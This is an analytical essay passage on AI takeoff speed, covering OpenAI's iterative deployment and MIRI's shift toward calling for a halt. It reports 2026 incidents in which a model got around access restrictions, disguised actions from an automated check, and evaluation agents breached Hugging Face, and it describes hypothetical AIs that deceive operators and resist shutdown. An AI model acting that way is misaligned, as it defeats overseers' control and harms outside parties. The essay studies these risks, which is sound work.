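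## Releasing systems in steps and learning from them

Among the large labs, OpenAI has most openly connected takeoff to the question of when to release a model. It releases each system and learns from it, a practice it calls iterative deployment. By 2025 it was defending this practice by arguing that AI progress is continuous, but it had given a different reason for its first staged release.

### GPT-2 and the 2023 strategy

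In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version because people might misuse it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and that some critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released progressively larger versions, then the full model that November. Someone worried about misuse could choose this kind of staged release whether they expected a slow or a fast takeoff.

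OpenAI made takeoff part of its public strategy in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would deploy increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with them, because he thought a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one. People would have time to see the benefits and harms for themselves, and governments could regulate while the stakes were still fairly low. He wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations, a concern similar to Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try.

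Some of his reasons had nothing to do with takeoff. He thought wider use of AI would generally do good, spread power and bring in more ideas. He expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the early ones were slow, and thought the labs might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. OpenAI would change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, such as helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

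In a footnote, Altman distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how fast takeoff is after that, which gives four combinations. He wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest. A month later he described the same four combinations to the podcaster Lex Fridman, and said the only way he knew to solve alignment was to iterate, learn early and limit the number of situations with only one chance to get it right. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* objects that limiting these situations is not enough unless none are left. At least one would remain, the first critical try, though practice on similar systems could improve the odds.

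### Why anyone would prefer AGI to arrive soon

It seems odd to fear AGI and want it sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an attempt by two outsiders, neither of them fully persuaded, to state the strongest case for Altman's preference. It has four premises:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow and continuous if AGI arrives soon.
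3. A month during takeoff is worth more for safety than a month before it.
4. People can get through a slow takeoff safely even if it starts soon.

The two outsiders conceded that a takeoff that was just as slow but came later would be even safer. The argument therefore holds only if waiting makes takeoff faster, and they gave two reasons why it might.

Compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could use for training but have not yet used. Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, and governments forbid larger runs for two years while chip production and company budgets keep growing. When the ban ends, a company could increase its largest run sixteenfold at once instead of in two fourfold steps. Using each year's chips that year would avoid the jump. But companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger models, and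 governments could also restrict chip production. One commenter thought restricting chip production would be easier than controlling software, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

OpenAI has also tried to increase the supply of computing power. When Altman's plans to raise huge sums for chip production became public in early 2024, critics said the plans would make takeoff faster. Chips create no overhang if developers use them immediately, but a larger stock of chips lets developers copy and run each software improvement on a larger scale. Altman has kept to this policy. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in Chinese in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), he named transistors and electricity as OpenAI's main physical bottlenecks and said he had badly underestimated how much computing AI would need.

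The other reason is that coordination may be easier early on. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, most of them acknowledged the danger, and training a leading model took so much computing power that everyone knew who was doing it. Waiting could bring in more companies, more countries and less cautious leaders. However, OpenAI's releases attracted competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, describes ChatGPT as a starting gun that massively increased interest in and spending on language models. A company that releases early to reach AGI while it has few rivals may therefore attract more of them.

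The premise about the value of time concerns how much a month during takeoff is worth compared with a month before it. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause before takeoff would shorten takeoff by about three months, since hardware would keep improving and developers would recover part of the lost progress afterwards. On that guess, pausing is a mistake only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter thought it was worth ten times as much for alignment research, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty. In Christiano's 2016 example, researchers who waited for the real system were at most four times as efficient. That upper limit would also favour going ahead, since the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of twelve. But these multiples apply only to research that benefits from having a powerful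 model to study, not to slow sequential work or negotiations between governments.

Even if all four premises are true, a company cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, as another commenter pointed out. It can move faster and hope that this makes takeoff slower. The discussion included invented odds for two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and moving faster reduces the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and moving faster raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. The average chance across both worlds is 25% with acceleration and 3% without. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that acceleration multiplies the chance of survival by ten in the second world. If acceleration raised that chance only from 5% to 5.5%, the average with acceleration would be 2.75%, and holding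 back would be slightly better.

The outsiders said they understood the last premise least, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is. For that premise, they relied on OpenAI's hope that each model can help align the next. Altman's preference therefore rests on his view of takeoff and on guesses about chip supply, rivals and alignment. Someone who shares his view of takeoff could reasonably reject any of those guesses.

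### The dispute over the 2025 statement

OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to see AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness", a phrase that could summarise Christiano's side of the 2018 debate.

OpenAI based its release policy on this contrast. If AGI arrives in a jump, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI also said that people's opinions of ChatGPT's release depended on which kind of progress they expected.

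Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, publicly disputed this history in March 2025. According to Nolan, he replied that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment. Brundage said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, and that security experts had thanked it for its caution. He said none of this had assumed that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. He suspected that the new account set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company keeps releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

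Brundage is right that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, as it now recommends doing. His account of the motive also fits OpenAI's statement, which gives "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding the model. Some people at OpenAI may still have thought of it as practice for AGI, but practising caution while mistakes do little harm makes sense under a gradual takeoff too. OpenAI's passage about its former caution has circulated in two wordings. In the version Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI called that caution "disproportionate" and said it "didn't release" GPT-2. In the other, the caution is "outsized" and OpenAI "initially didn't release" the model, which is closer to Brundage's history.

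Mowshowitz also defended the original decision. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately, but nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. GPT-2 proved harmless, but nobody knew that beforehand, and a staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop. He accepted iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, on condition that companies use it partly to work out when to stop. He thought companies could be much bolder with models they keep on their own servers, because they can withdraw them if something goes wrong.

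MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), written by a member of its staff, objects to the word "continuous" because progress can stay on trend without being slow. OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world afterwards would probably differ more from today's than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. The MIRI author found this forecast reasonable but not reassuring, since being able to predict an insane situation does not make it safe.

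The author took OpenAI to mean that centuries of change would fit into a few years. OpenAI said only that the change would start within a few years, not how long it would take. But in 2023 it had written that the final stages would probably be quick, so the reading is fair. Forecasts of continuous progress also support the objection. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Tom Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even without any discontinuity, and about 60% that it would last less than five. Continuous progress might therefore still leave developers little time to study each system.

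Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. The size of each step depends on the rate of progress and the time between releases. If progress becomes three times as fast, a company has to release three times as often to keep its steps the same size, and has a third as long to learn from each one. Progress that is continuous in the laboratory can therefore reach the public in large jumps.

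The MIRI author complained more broadly that OpenAI had reversed the burden of proof by relying on AI to help solve alignment without showing that such an AI would be safe to build. OpenAI also said it would learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The author replied that scientific honesty does not require anyone to run an experiment that may kill everyone, and compared OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with the way tobacco and oil companies once used gaps in the science to defend their products. OpenAI's position was more cautious than this comparison suggests, since it said it would test dangerous models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users or release only the tools they produce. But it did not say how dangerous models would have to be for it to stop building them.

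### Failures that tests missed

In July 2026 OpenAI described an unusually clear case of learning from use. About two months earlier it had announced that an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Staff in a limited, monitored trial then saw the model do things that no pre-release test had revealed. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

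In one case the model found a better method for a public contest to train small language models. OpenAI had told it to report the result only on an internal channel, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. After about an hour it found a way past the restrictions on its outside access and submitted the method. In another case it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised what it was doing to avoid detection by an automated check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so safeguards that checked one action at a time missed the purpose of the full sequence.

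OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that the model tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that tracks each task from start to finish and can stop it for a person to check. When researchers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and when it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no further serious evasion.

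OpenAI took this as proof of the value of iterative deployment. The case is a good example of the cycle, but the replay is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had designed them after seeing the situations it replayed. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public submission, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six successive records cited it. The leak did no harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. The case is also only loosely an example of "deployment", because everything OpenAI learned came from its own staff rather than from releasing the model to the public.

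In a more serious incident, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, the date of its account of the long-running model, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents was probably responsible, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation that was meant to be isolated. Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

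Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had found breaches similar to OpenAI's, in badly configured evaluations going back to April. At both companies, the harm to outsiders came from tests that were supposed to show whether a model was safe, so delaying the model's public release would not have prevented it.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

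In August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, a decision Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. In September OpenAI went further and paused most work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

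Only months earlier, Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment to do this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

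On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between companies and governments, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit such evaluators, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Three days after the essay, Altman said that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

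Both companies took the idea further on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the February policy, such a small gap would have been a reason not to pause, so Anthropic did more than its policy required.

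Amodei also asked for laws requiring testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic had already begun waiting 14 days voluntarily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* (2026). The proposal applies directly to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps build the next. A wait would set a minimum length for each cycle and give people time to find faults before they carry over to the next model. Critics of his September essay had worried that tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards.

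In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

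OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower the number. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If progress is continuous, no jump marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, so developers have to choose a number in advance. But a model's ability to evade monitoring may not improve at the same rate as its ability to predict text, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants other evaluations.

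### Working as intended or reaching its limits

People who favour iterative deployment can point to much in these events. Models failed visibly before any failure was catastrophic, and the companies used what they learned to improve their tests and monitoring. Leading developers then slowed down to their own disadvantage, and the heads of two competing labs publicly asked for limits on their own products. Altman had anticipated this kind of coordination at critical moments in his 2023 strategy. Under a sudden takeoff, the labs would have had none of these warnings.

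A critic can cite the same events as evidence that the method was failing. An outsider noticed the failure first, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI restored access to one model after fixing its known faults, then faced a far larger breach in July. In September it stopped work again when another agent got around its restrictions. If corrections were keeping up with capabilities, the companies would not have needed to stop. These failures were also all visible, and a model that misbehaved only when it was sure it would not be caught would have produced no incident to prompt a pause or a new test.

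The evidence supports the optimists' claims that weaker systems give warnings and that companies react to them. It also supports the critics' doubts about whether labs can contain a model while they study it, which iterative deployment also requires. A pause helps by giving developers more time to make corrections before the next, more capable system. If one round of corrections takes six weeks, Anthropic's delay allows one extra round. But this only works if the company pauses training as well as release. If it withholds a model while training better ones, its next release will be a larger step from what the public has already seen.

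Whether other companies follow will also matter. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and wanted shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Amodei said voluntary action would not be enough. Amodei and Altman have nevertheless both rejected an end to AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, but they also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

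### Whether Altman has changed his view of takeoff

Altman has not withdrawn the claim that progress is continuous. In his 2025 essay on a "gentle singularity", he described AI that speeds up AI research as "larval recursive self-improvement", a phrase that *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes. In the July 2026 interview he said humanity had entered the singularity, but he described it as a continuing exponential with no single point of ignition. He added that the curve might still go in very different directions.

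Altman's expectations about speed and his views on how to respond have changed more. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026) quotes him saying in November that it would be "very bad" for AI companies and the world to treat the next four years like the last four. He and Brockman worried that recursive self-improvement might gradually hand control to AI, by accident or by design. Brockman warned that as models do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning, researchers might lose one of their main ways of monitoring them. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman told an Amazon conference in early December that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027.

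This is still a forecast of continuous progress, but it is hard to reconcile with the slow takeoff that Altman called safest in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI treated continuity as a reason to release models and learn from them. By the end of 2026 its chief executive expected progress to be faster but still continuous, and was asking for limits on how far developers may advance before they can show that they are still in control.

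## MIRI's path from technical research to calling for a halt

In 2017 MIRI was trying to work more closely with companies whose AI development it now wants governments to halt. It had a joint research project with DeepMind, was on good terms with OpenAI, and hoped to compare views with both on how AGI might arrive. Over the next eight years MIRI gave many reasons for changing course, but it rarely cited takeoff speed.

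### Mathematics, then private experiments

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. Money and talent were flowing into AI, and leading laboratories openly said they were trying to build AGI. In a few months, AlphaGo had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best, without any large conceptual advance. MIRI concluded that fewer breakthroughs remained than it had thought. Its researchers now considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely, although as a group they still saw a medium-to-high probability that it would take longer.

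This was a change in when MIRI expected AGI to arrive, not how abruptly. Fast takeoff came up only in the title of an essay that MIRI recommended. Because MIRI now expected AGI sooner, it thought the existing labs would matter more, since new ones would have little time to catch up. It also thought it more likely that AGI would resemble the machine learning of the day.

That December, MIRI (2017) published a "strategic background" to its fundraiser. It started from a good long-term future and worked backwards to what people would have to do first:

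1. Humanity works out what a good future would be and brings it about.
2. It does this in a stable period, without having to hurry.
3. Before that, someone ends the period in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. They do it with some new technology.
5. They develop that technology with an AGI that carries out limited tasks.
6. The AGI is aligned and has no more ability than the job requires.
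7. Its developers are trustworthy, well ahead of their rivals, and understand how the system solves problems.
8. Years earlier, researchers had steered towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.

MIRI worked on the last step. Some readers thought the list was MIRI's own plan for building an AGI. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects this misreading. MIRI was describing the good outcome that it would find least surprising.

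Takeoff speed isn't mentioned in the list, but the seventh step is easier to imagine if takeoff is fast. The leading project needs a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, but in Christiano's slow takeoff its rivals would have systems nearly as good. In 2017 MIRI thought the most likely way to end the danger was for a careful project to build AGI first. Its main scenario didn't include an agreement not to build AGI.

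MIRI called its mathematical research "agent foundations". Traditional models of decision-making treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. A real AI is part of that world and much smaller than it, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. MIRI wanted a theory of reasoning that held under those conditions. For example, someone with unlimited time could calculate any digit of π, but someone who has to answer now should give a distant digit about a 10% chance of being 7. Until MIRI's researchers developed a method called logical induction in 2016, they had no satisfactory general account of how to assign such probabilities to mathematical facts.

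In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares described the purpose of its research as "deconfusion". Nobody at MIRI expected developers to build AGI out of logical induction. Soares could not think coherently about infinity at ten, but he could at twenty, because he had learned concepts that even the best mathematicians of 1700 lacked. He thought researchers were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. They could build one without understanding it, since human intelligence came from evolution, which involved no understanding at all. But evolution selected for reproduction, and it produced people who use birth control and want things that were merely associated with reproduction.

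Soares announced a new line of research that would use software as well as mathematics. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted an alternative that was as widely applicable, though not necessarily as fast or efficient, and whose results people could understand from the start. Soares thought that even if researchers made existing systems much more reliable, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. He rejected prosaic alignment for this reason, not because of takeoff speed.

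MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private. Soares said that publishing them might help someone build a dangerous AI sooner if they turned out to be like probability theory. People relied on probability theory to develop machine learning that classifies photographs, even though the theory can't do this by itself. MIRI's results might instead be like interval arithmetic, which makes a calculation more trustworthy by tracking its possible error but doesn't make computers faster. Soares also said that researchers thought more freely in private and that writing papers took time. He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit staff, get useful criticism and raise money.

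Throughout the update, Soares stressed that MIRI was in a hurry and said that many of its staff were alarmed by how quickly machine learning was improving. He also wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence the wider field or persuade anyone, because plenty of others were doing that and he thought MIRI was better at research.

### Losing hope in the research

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the new research had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the research to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow given how far off they thought AGI was and how hard they expected alignment to be. Some staff left. MIRI expected to spend about $7.4 million that year and had no settled plan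 for the next.

Takeoff is again not among the reasons, although it bears on them indirectly. Christiano expected AI to speed up alignment research before AI became dangerous, so a project that would take humans alone too long might still finish in time. Soares wrote of a deadline but did not discuss whether AI could help with the research before then.

MIRI was a small nonprofit that tried one unusual approach, so its failure is weak evidence about whether other approaches will work. But MIRI had separate objections to those approaches, and wrote that its disappointment with its own research had not made it less pessimistic about them.

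Yudkowsky made his pessimism public in November 2021, in the chat logs that also contain his debate with Christiano. He said he saw no way out by hard work alone, and that people could only prepare to take advantage of unexpected luck. He also predicted that governments would do nothing useful, which was consistent with his view that regulators might still be delaying self-driving cars when some company ended the world.

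On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had adopted a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". Because of the date, readers could treat the post as a joke, but its pessimism was the same as in the previous autumn. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that people should still aim to improve its chances of survival, however small. He measured success in units of dignity, each equal to a doubling of the odds of survival, so raising the probability from 0.01% to 0.02% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

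He meant this partly as a warning that people who find the likely future unbearable may assume some convenient solution will work and plan only for that world. Christiano gave almost the same advice in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote that even if alignment turns out to be easy, anyone who bets on one particular way it could be easy will probably pick the wrong one, so it is better to improve the odds in general.

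### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's answer

Yudkowsky set out the technical case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long and deliberately unpolished list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He would have accepted an AGI with just under a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it was powerful enough to end the danger. He thought alignment was possible, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

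Yudkowsky argued that researchers, who have no textbook of proven alignment methods, must succeed on the first critical try, and before somebody less careful builds an AGI. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so the leader would only delay the catastrophe by holding back. He concluded that someone would have to use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned one.

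Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He chose it to show roughly how much power such an act would need, and did not recommend it. An AI that could do it could also kill everyone, so it would be safe only if its developers had aligned it. A weak AI is safe because it can't do much harm, but Yudkowsky thought that nothing a weak AI could do would stop other developers.

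He also argued that practice on weak systems would miss much of the problem, because at some level of ability an AI will start to behave well in order to deceive its developers. If we know nothing about when this happens compared with other alignment problems, our best guess is that it comes somewhere in the middle, so about half of the problems would first appear in systems that might already be deceptive. Developers could try to produce these problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the important ones and reproduce them accurately.

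This argument doesn't require a jump in ability. Yudkowsky discusses takeoff separately, saying that fast gains are likely and could break many of the properties alignment depends on at about the same time. His evidence is again human evolution, in which contraception and much other technology arrived in a short burst after tens of thousands of years. But he attributes almost all of the danger to the need to succeed on the first critical try.

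Christiano's reply, written the same month, begins with a long list of agreements, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about takeoff and repeated tries than their reputations suggest. Christiano agreed that an AI catastrophe could look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. He expected that once AI had a large impact on the world, it would change the world beyond recognition within years rather than decades, and possibly within months. He also agreed that no existing alignment plan was very likely to work without major revision.

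| Question | Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin* | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|
| How much can people learn before the first critical try? | They can gather information, but many of the deadly problems will not appear naturally in safe systems | A lot, by ordinary trial and error, although nothing forces developers to finish learning before they build AGI |
| Must alignment survive a leap from weak systems to dangerous ones? | Yes, because developers cannot train an AI by letting it do deadly things and correcting it | No, because they will keep training as its intelligence gradually rises |
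| Will abilities jump? | Probably, and many safeguards may then fail together | Probably not, and Yudkowsky is clearly overconfident |
| Is self-improvement a threshold? | An AI that can improve itself enough to escape or build weapons is already at the critical try | No, AI will do research much as people do and gradually get better at it |
| What will the world look like when an AI can build deadly nanotechnology? | That AI could kill everyone within the same second | Other AIs will already have killed people in more boring ways, or greatly advanced human research |
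| How could aligned AI make people safe? | By a single pivotal act | By helping with alignment research, demonstrating the danger, and using up opportunities that a misaligned AI could exploit |

Christiano said he was mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them, so comparing his views with Yudkowsky's can't settle much. His point about gradual training is persuasive as a description of how developers work, but each stage must also avoid teaching the AI to conceal its motives. If researchers can solve deception in advance, as he hopes, Yudkowsky's estimate is less alarming, because half the problems need not stay hidden. But researchers would still need time to solve those problems, and if progress is fast they may have only a few months.

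Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed, separately from takeoff, about how strong the evidence was that alignment is hard. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's confidence came largely from personal experience working on the problem. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky mentions that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. Christiano considered this weak evidence. He thought MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve, and that society had made very little effort on alignment so far. He concluded that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was.

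A later commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that both men could be partly right about takeoff. AI might improve gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence. Developers who wanted to use human-level AI for alignment would have to stop at that point, which might be difficult.

### The sharp left turn

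*AGI Ruin* also claims that an AI's abilities will extend to new situations more readily than its alignment will. Soares made this central to his own argument that summer in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted that some team will eventually train an AI that becomes good enough at subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world more or less on its own. It need not have trained for its most impressive feats, just as humans did not evolve by building rockets. He argued that as its abilities spread to these new subjects, its good behaviour will prove shallow, and he called this a "sharp left turn".

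He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue the goals their operators describe, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one of its systems starts to understand the world well enough to do things that its training didn't cover. It keeps what it learned about avoiding wishful thinking because that still helps it, but what it learned about accepting shutdown now gets in the way of almost anything it might want, and it begins to resist and deceive its operators.

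Soares thought training would develop an AI's abilities more reliably than it would instil the goal its developers intended. An AI that predicts badly will fail at many different tasks, and each failure pushes it towards the same accurate ways of thinking. But many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so nothing comparable pushes the AI towards the intended one.

This is the clearest place in MIRI's case for an abrupt change, and Soares raised Christiano's objection himself. Surely some larger organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI and use it to prevent any one system from running away with the future. He answered that humans did not appear among a series of slightly less capable species that kept them in check. On measures such as flight speed, altitude and cargo, humans with machines broke sharply from the trend set by other animals. (He added that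 the turn did not require recursive self-improvement, since humans surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own minds.)

The two parts of his claim are separable, since alignment could fail to keep up even if abilities spread slowly. OpenMind would then see the AI resist shutdown in a few new situations and could try to correct it before the problem became dangerous. If abilities spread suddenly, the company would not have that chance. The argument is therefore much stronger if the change is sudden, but a gradual change would still be dangerous if the AI hid its resistance, or if correcting it taught it to do so.

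*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It tries to reconcile the two claims, partly by considering how much the AI acts by itself and how much people supervise it, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. Soares admitted that people who doubted his view might see little to change their minds until it was too late. He said that successfully getting language models to answer moral questions would not change his own mind. A better technical understanding of intelligence might, as might AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify those levels in advance.

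Soares did not consider alignment unusually hard as a scientific problem, and doubted it was very different in kind from other fields that humanity had mastered. He was pessimistic because he thought almost nobody was working on the central difficulties, and that most people would not see the need until too late. On this view, more time is very valuable.

### From "not in time" to "stop building"

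MIRI's conclusion that people must stop building more capable AI follows from several earlier claims:

1. A misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone.
2. Developers using existing methods would produce a misaligned one.
3. They are on course to build it before anyone has solved alignment.
4. If one developer refrains, others will build it instead.

In MIRI's view, nobody will have an aligned AI to stop the others, so people have to stop them by ordinary political means, and everywhere. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 that nobody could just decide not to build AGI, and that even if all the powerful actors held back, they would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped completely across the world. He mentioned that exception only in passing. MIRI kept the passage in a later edition, but by then it was calling for a worldwide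 stop.

None of the four claims mentions takeoff. A sudden takeoff would make the third claim more likely to be true by leaving no time for correction, but it could also be true under a gradual takeoff if alignment research is slow. The argument depends at least as much on alignment being hard to solve with existing methods, and Christiano thought nobody could yet be sure that it was.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it, and a week later he wrote in *TIME* magazine that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, countries would shut down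 large computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and lower the limit on training as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Yudkowsky objected to a six-month pause because he thought alignment research could take decades. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. If alignment takes thirty years and AGI is ten years away, researchers are twenty years short, and a six-month pause provides one-fortieth of the extra time they need. If they are only six months short, the same pause is enough. Someone who expected an abrupt takeoff but thought alignment was nearly solved could therefore accept a short pause, while someone with Yudkowsky's estimate would want a long one even if takeoff were gradual.

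The *TIME* article demanded a halt without predicting that governments would agree to one. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained why it had become more hopeful. It wrote that the release of ChatGPT and other events of the previous year had changed what people were willing to discuss, and that policymakers were talking about extinction, and more sensibly than before. MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope" that governments might prevent the development of unaligned superhuman AI, though it thought public opinion still had to move further. During 2023 it had therefore made policy work and public communication its top priorities, with technical research third.

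MIRI changed its plan because it had become somewhat more optimistic about politics, though not about alignment. If someone gives alignment a 1% chance of succeeding in time and an international halt a 5% chance, the halt is the better thing to work on, even though it will probably fail. Christiano had made nearly the same point in 2022, when he criticised Yudkowsky for preferring a pivotal act by an AI lab to ordinary political influence. He agreed that a policy restricting powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but its chances still seemed to him much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

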